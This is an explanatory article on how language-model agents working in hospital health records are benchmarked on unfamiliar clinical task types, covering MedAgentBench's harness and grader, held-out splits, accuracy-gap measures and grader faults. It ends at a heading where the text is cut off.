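# How language-model agents perform on clinical task types they have not seen

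## Clinical agents, their tasks and how they are graded

A clinical agent is a language model that carries out tasks in a hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software and database the hospital uses to keep patient data and order tests, drugs and referrals. The agent works step by step, calling a tool, reading the reply, and continuing until it has an answer to return or an order to place. Research on these agents focuses on clerical work, such as looking up a laboratory value, recording a blood pressure, or ordering a repeat test when the last one is too old. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *MedAgentBench* that physicians spend roughly 27 percent of their time on direct clinical care and the rest on paperwork and administration, which explains much of the interest in these agents. Commercial products already do some of this work by reading patient records. OpenAI now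 offers connections that let clinicians query patient charts without leaving ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026).

Developers build and tune an agent on certain kinds of task, but a hospital will eventually want it to do others, because a protocol has changed or a department has a new request. How well performance carries over to new kinds of task has so far differed a great deal between models. To understand these results, readers need to know what the agents do and what counts as success.

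### Requests, harness and grader

Agents mostly access health records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface for reading and writing them. FHIR divides a record into "resources" of fixed kinds. A laboratory result or vital sign is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and an order for a test or referral is a ServiceRequest. To read resources, a program sends a GET request that specifies the kind of resource, the patient and perhaps a code or date. To write one, it sends a POST request that contains the new resource as structured text. Most commercial EHR vendors support FHIR, so an agent that works on a test server could in principle work on a hospital's server.

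A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, sets its instructions, its tools, the format of its actions and the number of steps it may take, and passes requests and replies between the model and the tools. In the harness that Jiang and colleagues built, the prompt contains the task and a list of nine FHIR functions, and each reply from the model must be a single GET request, a single POST request, or a call to finish with a list of answers. Any other text counts as an invalid action, and the attempt fails. The attempt also fails if it runs past eight rounds. When the agent finishes, the harness saves the whole conversation, and a second program, the grader, checks the answers and orders against what the task required.

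These details affect scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the twelve models in the first evaluation, produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its request in a code block. Those cases counted as failures even if the model had found the right patient and the right test. A score on such an evaluation therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

### One task, step by step

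Magnesium replacement is a good example because its rule is short but there are many ways to break it. *Hypomagnesemia* (Lewis, 2025) defines low magnesium as a blood level under 1.8 mg/dL and lists seizures and disturbed heart rhythm among its effects. Munson Healthcare's *Electrolyte Replacement Order*, a form for an outpatient infusion clinic, calls for 2 grams of intravenous magnesium sulfate for a level of 1.5 to 1.8 and 4 grams for a level of 1.2 to 1.4.

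Suppose a clinician asks an agent to find a patient's latest magnesium result from the last 24 hours and, if it is low, to order a replacement dose by that table. Along with the instruction comes some context of the sort that a hospital's EHR administrators maintain: the current time (10:15 on 13 November 2023), the code under which the record files magnesium ("MG"), the code of the drug, and the table itself. A correct run goes like this:

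1. The agent sends a GET request for the patient's Observations with the code MG, newest first.
2. The server returns a list of results with their times. The newest is 1.4 mg/dL, from five o'clock that morning, so it falls inside the 24 hours.
3. The agent reads 4 grams off the table and sends a POST request with a MedicationRequest that names the patient, the drug, the dose and the route.
4. The agent finishes and returns 1.4.

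Suppose the newest result is instead three days old. The server still returns it, and the agent can tell that it is too old to use only by comparing two dates. The agent should report that no result is available (MedAgentBench uses −1 for this) and order nothing, because it has no valid level from which to calculate a dose. An agent that skips the comparison will order a drug based on an outdated result. Munson Healthcare's form accepts laboratory results up to 96 hours old, so the same result would support an order at that clinic. The agent has to take the time window from the task because medical knowledge can't determine which one applies.

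The agent can also get the dose wrong, by reading 1.4 correctly and then taking 2 grams from the neighbouring row. Or it can correctly return 1.4 and stop without sending the order. This last failure is easy to overlook because nothing in the conversation shows it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, five times on each of 50 tasks with identical inputs. At a setting that lets the model's wording vary, it placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and in 26 of those it placed one in some runs but not in others. The right action is sometimes to order nothing, so some of the orders may have been mistakes, but the right action for each task was the same in all five runs.

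The magnesium order is a task type, a group of tasks that follow the same steps for different patients (some papers call this a workflow). The task for one patient is a task instance. Instances of one type differ in their numbers and sometimes in their outcome. The benchmark *ART* (2026) contains an instance of a closely related type in which a 67-year-old man has a magnesium level of 1.8, the threshold is 1.7, and the correct action is to order nothing. For a patient at 1.4, the same steps end in an order.

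The potassium order in MedAgentBench is a different task type from the magnesium order. In both, the agent looks up a level, compares it with a threshold and orders a replacement if the level is low. But the potassium dose comes from a formula instead of a table. It is 10 milliequivalents (mEq) for every 0.1 by which the level falls short of 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 needs 10 × (3.5 − 3.2) / 0.1 = 30 mEq. The drug has a different code and is given by mouth, and the agent must also order a blood test for eight the next morning. A test on unseen task types measures how much practice on the shared steps helps an agent that has not practised the rest.

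### The two versions of MedAgentBench

Most of the evidence comes from MedAgentBench, which a group at Stanford University published in 2025. Two internal medicine physicians, Kameron Black and Jonathan Chen, wrote its 300 tasks, 30 of each of ten types. They chose common jobs from hospital wards and outpatient clinics, such as finding a patient's record number from a name and date of birth, averaging blood glucose over a day, documenting a blood pressure, ordering an overdue test, and referring a patient to orthopedic surgery. Half of the tasks are queries, which need only read requests, and half are actions, which may need a write request.

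The patient records come from Stanford's research data warehouse and cover 100 real people, all of whom had an inpatient sodium test ordered on the morning of 13 November 2023. The team replaced names and record numbers with invented ones, shifted the dates, and loaded about 785,000 records into an open-source FHIR server. Jiang and colleagues warn that this cohort, which comes from one hospital, does not represent the general population.

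This benchmark's harness never carries out a write, which matters for everything built on the benchmark. Restarting the server takes about 90 seconds, and a server that agents had altered would need a restart before each task, so the team decided to forward only GET requests. When the agent sends a POST request, the harness checks that the text parses, replies that the request succeeded, and leaves the database unchanged. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed this when their agents sent 189 ServiceRequests over 1,000 runs and the server afterwards held none of them. The audit *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that agents get no notice of this in the prompt.

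Chen, Postelnik and colleagues published the second version, *MedAgentBench v2*, later in 2025. It includes both a better agent and 300 new tasks to test it on. The agent's prompt required a written plan before any action. The agent also had tools that meant the model didn't have to write web requests itself, a calculator, and a finish tool that enforced the type of the answer. To create the new tasks, Sam Postelnik gave o3, an OpenAI model, the full records of two patients, the list of tools and ten tasks from the first version as a guide, and asked for ten new tasks per patient. Black, the physician from the first version, rated the proposals and picked the ten most relevant to clinical work. Postelnik then made 30 instances of each by substituting random patients.

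The new types require more steps and more decisions. In one, the agent must check whether a patient with a kidney tumour has had a scan in the last three months and, if not, order a scan and a referral. In another, it must find every active opioid prescription that lacks a matching order for naloxone, the overdose antidote, and add the missing order. A thyroid task depends on two raised hormone readings at least a month apart. Eric Chen ran the agent on these tasks without prior knowledge of them and without changing the agent beforehand. In studies that use "version 2" as a test, the term usually refers to these ten types, run with a different agent.

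### What the grader checks and what it ignores

Grading is all or nothing. For a query, the grader compares the agent's answer with the output of a reference solution, and both content and form must match. If the expected answer is the bare number 5.4, the sentence "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" fails. For an action, hand-written rules check the POST request in the saved conversation, including details such as the resource type, patient, code and dose. Each agent gets one attempt per task, which Jiang and colleagues justify by arguing that one wrong action in a clinic can do serious harm.

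Strict grading is partly justified, since a real server will reject a badly formed order even when the reasoning behind it is sound. But it sometimes penalises an answer only for its format. Chen and colleagues describe a task that asks for a patient's average heart rate over the past six hours and over the past twelve. When no readings existed, their agent returned a single −1 instead of the two the grader required, and the attempt counted as wrong.

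The grader gives no partial credit, so in the magnesium task a slightly wrong dose, a forgotten order and an order for the wrong patient all score zero. In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, 22 of the 43 tasks with orders failed all five times, although the orders differed. Nothing is written to the record, so the grader does not test whether a real record system would have accepted the order. It also does not assess whether the prescribed rule is good medicine. The preprint *Don't stop the heart* objects to the potassium task because small dosing errors with potassium can cause lethal heart rhythms and a single dosing rule does not reflect the complexity of the decision. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), which uses both versions of the benchmark, describes its scores as measures of procedural reliability rather than clinical correctness or patient outcomes, and that description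 seems right for every MedAgentBench score.

### Scores, old and new

In the first evaluation, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, solved 69.67% of the 300 tasks. It did much better on queries (85.33%) than on actions (54.00%), and it solved every task that needed one step but only 23.33% of those that needed three or more. The weakest, a small Mistral model, solved 4%. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues' improved agent, running on GPT-4.1, solved 91.0% of the same tasks, and 98.0% once its prompt included notes on its own earlier mistakes. Both the model and the harness had changed, so the comparison with 69.67% does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

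These figures are out of date, so the table sets the 2025 scores of two models beside results from July 2026. The newer scores on the original tasks come from *Cura 1T*, in which Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a healthcare model of that name and compared it with general models. The scores on corrected tasks come from *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, in which Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) repaired faults in both versions and removed many of the tasks where doing nothing was correct, leaving 508.

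| Model | Original 300 tasks | Corrected tasks, version 1 | Corrected tasks, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.7% (2025) | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% (2025) | 73.5% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 82.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 86.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | – | – |
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | – | – |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the Cura 1T team used its own harness, with native tool calls to a running server, while Mantravadi and colleagues kept the original one for these models. Still, the best models now differ only slightly on the original tasks, with Cura 1T leading Claude Opus 4.8 by one task out of 300. Longer clinical work remains much harder. GPT-5.5 succeeds 46.3% of the time on the tasks in *PhysicianBench*, by Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, which take it about 42 turns on average.

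### Familiar and unseen task types

The Cura 1T team kept the benchmark's tasks out of the training data, but it studied the model's failures on them and wrote synthetic examples that required the same kinds of order for new patients. A hospital can therefore use the 94% score to estimate how the model would perform on more tasks of the benchmark's ten types, but the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on other types.

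In-distribution accuracy is the share of new task instances that an agent solves when their task types were part of its development. For example, an agent developed on the magnesium order for some patients is tested on the same order for other patients. Held-out accuracy is the share of instances that it solves when their whole task type was left out of development, as when an agent is tested on the potassium order without any earlier exposure to it. Many papers label held-out accuracy OOD (out-of-distribution) or out-of-domain, and report in-distribution accuracy simply as "test" accuracy. Development here means anything that shaped the agent, including training the model's weights, rewriting its prompt or giving it notes on past errors.

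In the first test of this kind, Chen and colleagues' agent, which was built around the ten original task types, solved 266 of the 300 new tasks (88.67%), slightly below its 91.0% on the old ones. The new tasks were more complex but also less ambiguous, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of novelty. Taken at face value, though, the scores suggest that an agent good at ten clinical task types will be nearly as good at ten more.

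The experiments with GRASP make that hard to believe as a general rule. In GRASP, a model turns its own failures into skills, which are short written procedures added to the agent's prompt, and keeps only those that pass a check. Moll and colleagues applied it to several models, using eight of the ten original task types for development and holding out the other two. With the skills it had written, GPT-4.1 solved 84.9% of new instances of the familiar types, and GPT-5.4, at low reasoning effort, solved 85.4%. On the two unseen types, GPT-4.1 solved 27.2% and GPT-5.4 solved 80.6%. Each figure is an average over three repetitions. GPT-4.1's held-out score varied widely among them, but not enough to plausibly explain a 53-point difference. A hospital that had tested both agents only on familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either.

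## How a test that holds out whole task types is built

Whether a test can reveal a difference like the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 depends on how its builders divide the tasks between development and testing, and on what they count as new. A task can be new to an agent in several ways. In the table below, the agent has practised the magnesium order, except in the row on diagnoses, where it names a patient's likely diagnoses.

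| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The magnesium order for a patient the agent has not dealt with | Steps, rule, wording, database |
| Wording | "Mg low? Replace per protocol" instead of the usual full instruction | Steps, rule, database |
| Diagnosis | A patient with a rare metabolic disease, after practice on pneumonia and heart failure | The question, the database |
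| Task type | The potassium order | Database, interface |
| Database | The magnesium order in a record system with other tables and codes | The clinical rule |

When a hospital buys an agent developed elsewhere, the agent faces new patients, new phrasing and a new database all at once on the first day, and new task types later. Researchers try to vary one of these at a time so that they can tell which one causes a failure.

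### What a random split tests

Researchers usually test a learning system by shuffling the tasks, developing on most of them and testing on the rest. On a benchmark like MedAgentBench, this mostly tests how the system handles new patients. If a team shuffled the benchmark's 300 tasks and set aside 60 for testing, the chance that all 30 tasks of a given type would be in the test set is less than one in a billion billion. Every type will therefore appear in both the development and test sets. The wording of the test tasks will hardly be new either, since Liu and colleagues note that all tasks of one type come from a single template.

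Mantravadi and colleagues divided the 508 tasks in their corrected benchmark, MedAgentBench-v3, into 401 for training and 107 for testing. They stratified the split, keeping the proportions of each benchmark version, task type and kind of correct outcome (an order or no order) the same on both sides. They deliberately kept every type in both sets because they wanted to compare ways of training on the same types. The benchmark also reuses about 100 patients across all its types, so a patient in a magnesium test task may already have appeared in a potassium training task, and only the pairing of patient and type is new.

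For example, the grader accepts the naloxone order only with one exact clinical code, which Mantravadi and colleagues found that their small model could not discover by trial and error. When they trained the model on worked examples containing the code, it reproduced the code for test patients. A random split counts that as success, which is right for a hospital that needs more naloxone orders, but the result doesn't show whether the model can place an order whose code appeared in none of the examples.

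### Two types out of ten: GRASP

Moll and colleagues designed their test to measure performance on new patients and on new task types at once. For each version of MedAgentBench separately, they proceeded as follows:

1. They set aside two of the ten task types, with all 60 of their tasks.
2. They divided the 30 tasks of each remaining type into 12 for development, 10 for validation and 8 for testing. Over eight types this gives 96, 80 and 64 tasks.
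3. They ran the agent through the development tasks five times, in batches of 48. After each batch the model proposed changes to its skills, and the method kept a change only if it passed a check on other development tasks.
4. After each of the five passes, they scored the current skills on the 80 validation tasks and saved the best version so far.
5. They froze the best version and scored it once on the 64 test tasks and once on the 60 held-out tasks.

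The last step makes the scores trustworthy. The highest of five validation scores is partly due to luck, so the team needed fresh tasks to measure how well the chosen skills work. If they had looked at the held-out score while still adjusting the method, the held-out types would have become part of development. The validation tasks all come from the eight familiar types, so the procedure picks the skills that work best on those types without testing whether they transfer to new ones. A hospital is in the same position because it can't validate an agent on tasks it doesn't have yet.

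Moll and colleagues identify the held-out types only by number: 6 and 7 in version 1, and 5 and 7 in version 2. In the list of named types by Mantravadi and colleagues, types 6 and 7 of version 1 are the average blood glucose over a day and the most recent blood glucose. If both teams use the same numbering, the held-out scores that separated GPT-4.1 from GPT-5.4 come from two closely related glucose queries. Neither query calls for an order, so the scores would not show whether either model can place the right order under an unfamiliar protocol. Types 5 and 7 of version 2 in the same list are magnesium replacement and a protocol for a prolonged QTc interval, a warning sign on the electrocardiogram (ECG). This match is less certain because Moll and colleagues' summary of the version 2 topics mentions oncology referrals but not magnesium.

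### Six types out of 32: MedicalRSI

Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026) built a wider test for *MedicalRSI*, a method in which one model carries out the tasks and writes skills for itself from its failures. They combined the ten task types from each version of MedAgentBench with twelve more. Clinicians had helped to write draft templates of these twelve for version 2, but its makers did not adopt them. Wang and colleagues wrote the missing context and graders in the style of version 2.

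Each of the 32 task types has 20 training tasks and 10 test tasks. The team held out six types at random, two from each of the three sources, and trained on the other 26. That gives 520 training tasks and 320 test tasks, of which 260 belong to familiar types and 60 to held-out ones. Random selection keeps a team from choosing, even unintentionally, types that suit its method. The team did not train on the 120 training tasks from the held-out types and used them for a separate check instead.

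The overall score on this benchmark can hide weak performance on unseen task types, because familiar types supply 81% of the test tasks. An agent that solved 90% of the familiar tasks and only 50% of the unseen ones would still score 82.5% overall. To test unseen types on a larger scale, the team later wrote fifteen more types with 30 tasks each, using the same patient records. Five involve reading or computing a value, four involve ordering tests after a laboratory result, three involve reviewing medication, and three involve placing a referral or recording vital signs.

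Wang and colleagues built a second test from *MedAgentGym* (2025), a collection of about 72,000 biomedical tasks that agents solve by writing code. They used a part in which the agent answers clinical questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The queries run on records from MIMIC-III, a research database of critical-care patients. *MedAgentGym* has its own division into internal and external datasets, but almost every question template in this part occurs only once, so no type could supply both training and test tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore pooled the questions and regrouped them by the form of the correct query. They replaced every value in each query, such as a patient number or a date, with a blank, and treated questions whose queries were then identical as one type.

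From the types with at least 30 questions they drew 26 for training. From the remaining types with at least 10 questions they drew six to hold out, on one further condition. They blanked out the names of tables and columns as well, so that only the skeleton of the query remained, and compared the skeletons by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct tokens (words and symbols) that two queries share, divided by the number that occur in either:

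J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity between a held-out type's skeleton and that of every training type had to be below 0.8, where similarity is the number of distinct tokens two skeletons share divided by the number that occur in either. If two skeletons have ten distinct tokens each and share nine, their similarity is 9/11 = 0.82, which is too high. If they share eight, it is 8/12 = 0.67, which is allowed. The rule removes a question about a patient's latest drug when the training set has one of the same form about the latest laboratory test. The two groups still differ in that the held-out types come from a pool that includes less common forms of question, which may be harder for reasons unrelated to practice.

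### Rare diagnoses as another kind of novelty

*AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) also reports "out-of-distribution" results, but it holds out something other than task types. Its agent searches a patient's record up to a given moment and predicts what comes next. All six task types (diagnoses, laboratory tests, microbiology, prescriptions, procedures and transfers between wards) appear in every part of the benchmark.

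The team divided the cases from one database, MIMIC-IV, by how rare the correct answers are. Each case gets a weight, the average over its correct labels of one divided by the number of times that label occurs:

w = (1/n) × Σ 1/count(label)

where n is the number of correct labels. Take a patient with two diagnoses that occur 10,000 and 5,000 times in the database (invented numbers). The weight is (0.0001 + 0.0002) / 2 = 0.00015. If the second diagnosis occurs only ten times, the weight rises to (0.0001 + 0.1) / 2, or about 0.05. Cases above the average weight go into the rare subset and all others into the common one, so a single unusual diagnosis can be enough to make a case "rare". The labels for diagnoses are 283 broad categories, which means that a rare label is an uncommon category rather than one uncommon disease.

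Liao and colleagues give methods that learn from experience 100 practice cases per task type, all from the common subset, then test them on both the common and rare subsets. The comparison measures whether experience with common conditions helps with rare ones. It does not fully isolate the effect of rarity, because rare cases in the diagnosis task also have about half as many correct labels on average (6 against 12) and less than half as many records to search. A third subset adds a new database, MIMIC-III, which has different tables. All three subsets use task types the agent has already practised.

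The word "external" is used just as loosely. *MedUIGym* (2026), a collection for training and testing agents that operate clinical software through its graphical interface, draws on 17 benchmark sources, eight for training and testing and nine for external tests. One internal and one external source contain different questions about the same MIMIC-IV database, so an external task can still use the records on which the agent trained.

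### Raw gap and transferred gain

Once a test has familiar and held-out types, the obvious figure to report is the difference between them:

raw gap = in-distribution accuracy − held-out accuracy

For Chen and colleagues' agent, tested on the ten new types of version 2, it was only 2.3 points. The trouble with this figure is that it compares different tasks. If the held-out types are harder, the gap is large even for an agent that has learned nothing from the familiar ones. To find out what learning contributed, researchers have to run the same model on the held-out types without the learning method:

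transferred gain = held-out accuracy with the method − held-out accuracy without it

The corresponding rise on familiar types can be called the familiar gain. The raw gap after learning then has three parts:

raw gap after = raw gap before + familiar gain − transferred gain

Two invented agents show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar types, before → after learning | 60% → 80% | 50% → 80% |
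| Held-out types, before → after learning | 20% → 40% | 75% → 75% |
| Raw gap after learning | 40 points | 5 points |
| Familiar gain | 20 points | 30 points |
| Transferred gain | 20 points | 0 points |

Agent A scores 40 points lower on unseen task types than on familiar ones, but that gap existed before it learned anything, and its full gain on familiar types carried over to the unseen ones. Agent B scores almost equally well on both, but only because the unseen types happened to be easy for it. What it learned did not improve its scores on them. Comparing only the raw gaps would favor Agent B's method, which is the wrong choice for a hospital whose tasks change.

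Real splits do contain such differences. On version 2 of MedAgentBench, all five models that Moll and colleagues tested scored higher on the held-out types than on the familiar ones before they had any skills. The transferred gain also has a weakness, because a model that already solves 90% of the held-out tasks can gain at most ten points. It is safest to read the gain beside the starting score. For a hospital deciding whether to use an agent on a new task, held-out accuracy still matters most, since an agent that improves from 20% to 40% is still wrong more often than right.

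### What "unseen" can mean

Whether a task type is unseen depends on the history of the agent being tested. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, describes the 300 tasks that version 2 added as a test of generalisation to unseen workflows. They were such a test for the agent Chen and colleagues made them for, but the agents in GRASP and MedicalRSI practised on most of the version 2 types. An agent's history can include more than the split suggests in at least three ways.

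A held-out task type may be nearly a copy of a training type. Wang and colleagues state a similarity limit for their SQL tasks but none for MedAgentBench, where one of their six held-out types closely resembles types in the training set.

| | Potassium check (held out) | Haemoglobin check (training) | Glucose check (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if the latest value within 24 hours is | above 5.5 mmol/L | below 7 g/dL | above 300 mg/dL |
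| Order at once | ECG | Transfusion of one unit of red cells | Blood test for ketones |
| Repeat the first test after | 2 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |

After training, the model solved 70% of the ten potassium test tasks without any skill written for them, against 43.3% across all six held-out types. Ten tasks is a small sample, and some types are easier than others, but the difference is what one would expect if practice on related task types had helped. The potassium check may still be the most relevant test for hospitals that add protocols similar to the ones they have, as they often do. Success on it is not evidence, though, that the model can handle tasks with a different structure.

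A search for copied text would probably miss such closely related tasks. *MedAgentGym* checks for contamination by searching for matching runs of ten tokens. The potassium and glucose instructions for two different patients share at most nine consecutive words.

The model may also have been trained on the benchmark before anyone began to develop an agent on it. Jiang and colleagues released MedAgentBench publicly in early 2025, and the training data of later models may include its tasks. There is little direct evidence of this. Mantravadi and colleagues suspect that the code for an orthopaedic referral was in the training data of large models, because most of them get that order right but fail the naloxone order, which they say needs the same code. Their own results by task type undo this contrast, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 100% on naloxone. Even a memorised code could come from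 an ordinary list of medical terms rather than from the benchmark. The transferred gain is partly protected from this problem, unlike the held-out accuracy and the raw gap, because anything memorised in the original training raises the score both with and without the learning method, and much of it cancels out in the subtraction.

Answers can leak through the learning method too. In GRASP, the model that writes the skills sees the correct answers to development tasks and could copy them into a skill. Moll and colleagues searched all 106 sets of skills for answers. They found 30 values from particular development tasks, all inside worked examples. The only answers they found from the test or held-out tasks were four general constants, such as a factor for converting calcium units.

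The third possibility is that the method sees the test tasks before the score counts. In MedicalRSI, the trained model first attempts the ten test tasks of an unseen type without a skill. It then reads its attempts, learns which ones succeeded but not the correct answers, and writes 16 alternative skills. It attempts the same ten tasks again with each skill, and the reported score is the average over the 16. Wang and colleagues took this protocol from earlier work, checked whether it inflates the results, and found that seeing the particular test tasks made little difference. When the model wrote its skills from the 20 unused training tasks of each held-out type, its held-out accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.0%, and none of the four comparison methods lost accuracy on those types.

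In both versions of the check, however, the model had practised the type and received grades before the attempts that counted. Moll and colleagues' agent had done neither, because its skills were frozen before it saw any task of the held-out types. Its score estimates how well an agent would do the first time a hospital gave it a new kind of task, while Wang and colleagues' score estimates how well it would do after a batch of graded practice.

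## Why task types differ in difficulty before any learning

As a baseline, Moll and colleagues ran each of their five models without any skills. In these runs the agent had practised neither the eight "familiar" task types nor the two held-out ones, so the large differences between the two groups came from the tasks and from how the harness and the grader handle them.

| Model, without skills | Version 1: familiar → held-out | Raw gap | Version 2: familiar → held-out | Raw gap |
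|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.6% → 8.7% | 31.9 | 61.1% → 75.2% | −14.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47.7% → 3.1% | 44.6 | 20.4% → 83.6% | −63.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 54.2% → 18.1% | 36.1 | 44.6% → 76.3% | −31.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.5% → 0.3% | 45.2 | 70.5% → 84.9% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (low effort) | 45.1% → 1.7% | 43.4 | 59.9% → 82.7% | −22.8 |

Every model did far worse on the held-out types in version 1 and better on them in version 2. The scores are averages over three or five repetitions with standard deviations of at most 7.3 points, so variation between runs doesn't explain the reversal.

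These starting gaps affect how to interpret the scores after learning. With its learned skills, GPT-4.1 had a raw gap of 57.7 points in version 1 (84.9% against 27.2%). By the formula in the previous section, that gap is 45.2 (the gap before learning) + 39.4 (the familiar gain) − 26.9 (the transferred gain), so nearly four-fifths of it existed before learning. But the starting gap does not explain why GPT-5.4 finished so far ahead of GPT-4.1 on the same two types, since both models began near zero on them.

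### Task types that reward doing nothing

In their audit of the benchmark, Mantravadi and colleagues ran a null agent, which finishes at once without calling a tool, on all 600 tasks in the two versions. It passed 41.7% of them. The patients weren't selected for low magnesium or an untreated thyroid problem, so the rule in a task often requires no order.

Four task types in version 2 are especially lopsided, in that most patients need no action. Each type has 30 patients. Nine need action under the urinary catheter protocol, three under the prolonged QTc interval protocol, two under the magnesium replacement protocol and one under the thyroid protocol.

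It is uncertain whether doing nothing is right for 41.7% of tasks overall. That figure corresponds to 250 tasks, but the audit's breakdown by type lists 463 tasks that need an answer or an order, which leaves only 137 (23%). *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order, while the audit's breakdown lists 44. If three is correct, the number of tasks that reward inaction rises to 178, still well short of 250. Some graders may also accept an empty answer to a task that needs a real one. Even if only 137 tasks reward inaction, an agent can pass more than a fifth of the benchmark without opening a record.

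Most models also do better when a patient needs no action than when they must place the right order. On the corrected benchmark, GPT-5.5 passed 93.3% of the tasks that needed no action and 77.3% of the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 95.6% and 76.5%. GPT-4o was the exception, at 68.9% and 74.7%. For most models, a task type in which few patients need an order will therefore look easy, even if the order itself is difficult.

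The held-out scores in version 2 are probably high because most of the held-out patients need no order. If Moll and colleagues number the types as the audit does, they held out magnesium replacement and the QTc protocol, where 55 of the 60 patients need nothing. An agent that never ordered anything would score 91.7% on those tasks. GPT-5.5 failed all five tasks in these two types that needed an order, so if it correctly ordered nothing for the other patients at its usual rate of 93.3%, it would score about 86%. That is close to what GPT-4.1 (84.9%) and GPT-5.4 (82.7%) scored in GRASP. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 20% of the familiar tasks, so it is unlikely to have mastered two unfamiliar protocols, but it could easily score 84% by ordering nothing.

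This is an inference, because the match between the two lists of task types is uncertain for magnesium. The match is fairly secure for the QTc protocol, which is seventh in both lists. Running a null agent on those 60 tasks would settle the question. If the inference is right, the held-out score in version 2 is almost no evidence that an agent can carry out an unfamiliar protocol, and a learning method that made an agent more likely to place orders could lower the score.

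To correct the imbalance, Mantravadi and colleagues capped the number of no-action tasks in each type at the number of tasks that need action. This lowered the null agent's score to 8.9%, but it also left very few tasks in some types, with only two for thyroid.

### What the graders demand

Some task types are hard because of faults in their graders. In version 2, the grader for follow-up scans used the computer's real date instead of the benchmark's date in November 2023. If a patient had a scan in September 2023, an agent told that it is November 2023 correctly orders nothing, but a grader run in 2026 treats the scan as years old and requires a new one. The fault affected four of the type's 30 tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues fixed the date, but the fault may not be entirely gone. Their breakdown still lists all 30 tasks as needing an order, and four of the six models they tested score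 87% on this type, or 26 out of 30, which is the score a model would get if it failed only the four affected tasks.

Three other types required formats that were not stated in the task. In the version 1 types for magnesium and potassium orders, the grader accepted the route of administration only as a plain word such as "IV" and rejected the structured code that FHIR also allows. The heart-rate type in version 2 required a list of two values. Mantravadi and colleagues added these requirements to the prompts, yet all six models still scored 0% on the heart-rate type. Five of the six averaged a day's blood glucose without error, so arithmetic does not explain the failure. A problem with the grader or the prompt is more likely when capable models fail all 30 tasks of a simple type.

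The near-zero scores on the held-out types in version 1, which are probably the average and the most recent blood glucose, may have a similar cause. GPT-4.1 solved 0.3% of these tasks in GRASP, while the older GPT-4o, in the audit, solved every average task and a third of those for the most recent value. One possible cause is the code for this measurement. Clinicians call it CBG, for capillary blood glucose, but the record files it under "GLU". Mantravadi and colleagues credit much of their small model's improvement on this type during training to learning that code. An agent that searches under the wrong code fails for every patient, so one missing fact can keep the score for a whole type near zero, and learning it can raise the score sharply.

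### Decisions, lookups and exact codes

Mantravadi and colleagues sorted the 20 task types into three classes, mainly to predict which a model could learn by trial and error. The table also shows GPT-5.5's scores on tasks that need an answer or an order.

| Class | Types | What the agent must do | Examples, with GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 11 | Compare a value or date with a rule and act on the result | Flu vaccine 93%, follow-up scan 87%, prevention of blood clots 25% |
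| Lookup | 6 | Find a value in the record and return it | Patient's age 100%, record number 93%, most recent blood glucose 40% |
| Format knowledge | 3 | Place an order that contains one exact code | Orthopaedic referral 100%, naloxone 100%, intravenous magnesium 0% |

In the format-knowledge class, an order fails if its code is wrong, even when the patient, drug and dose are right. An agent can't use medical reasoning to get from "intravenous magnesium" to the product code 0338-1715-40. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 14 magnesium tasks that needed an order in version 1, and both such tasks in version 2. A prompt that supplies the drug's code, like the one in the worked magnesium example, would remove this obstacle, so the difficulty of these task types depends partly on what the hospital writes into the task.

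For strong models, the classes are a poor guide to difficulty. Each class contains task types that GPT-5.5 almost always solves and types that it usually fails. The classes also don't capture differences between models. GPT-4o found the right record number from a name and date of birth in 7% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro always found it. Before any training, the small open model Qwen3-8B solved 86% of the flu vaccine tasks but none of the tasks that ask for a patient's age, which GPT-5.5 always solves.

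Because of these differences, held-out accuracy depends heavily on which task types are held out. Suppose a team tested GPT-5.5 on the tasks in the corrected benchmark that need an answer or an order. With the same model and no learning in between, the team would report a held-out accuracy of 100% if it held out the patient's age and the recording of blood pressure, but less than 2% if it held out the heart-rate averages and the repeat orders for HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar.

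### Running out of steps

The harness can also make a type difficult. Moll and colleagues stop an agent after eight actions. The server returns long lists of results in pages, and requesting each further page takes an action. On types 8 and 10 of version 2, GPT-5.4 reached the limit in 37 to 40% of its attempts because it was still paging through results. These failures account for six or seven of the 64 test tasks, or about ten points of accuracy.

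Both types were in the familiar group, so the limit lowered the familiar score and widened the reversed gap in version 2. If the team had held them out instead, the limit would have lowered the held-out score.

An agent can solve these task types within a short limit. If the numbering matches the audit's, they are naloxone orders and COVID boosters. In the original harness, which also allows eight rounds, GPT-5.5 solved every task of those two types that needed an order. An agent can save actions by filtering its search, for example by drug code, so the server returns fewer results.

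### Longer tasks and newer agents

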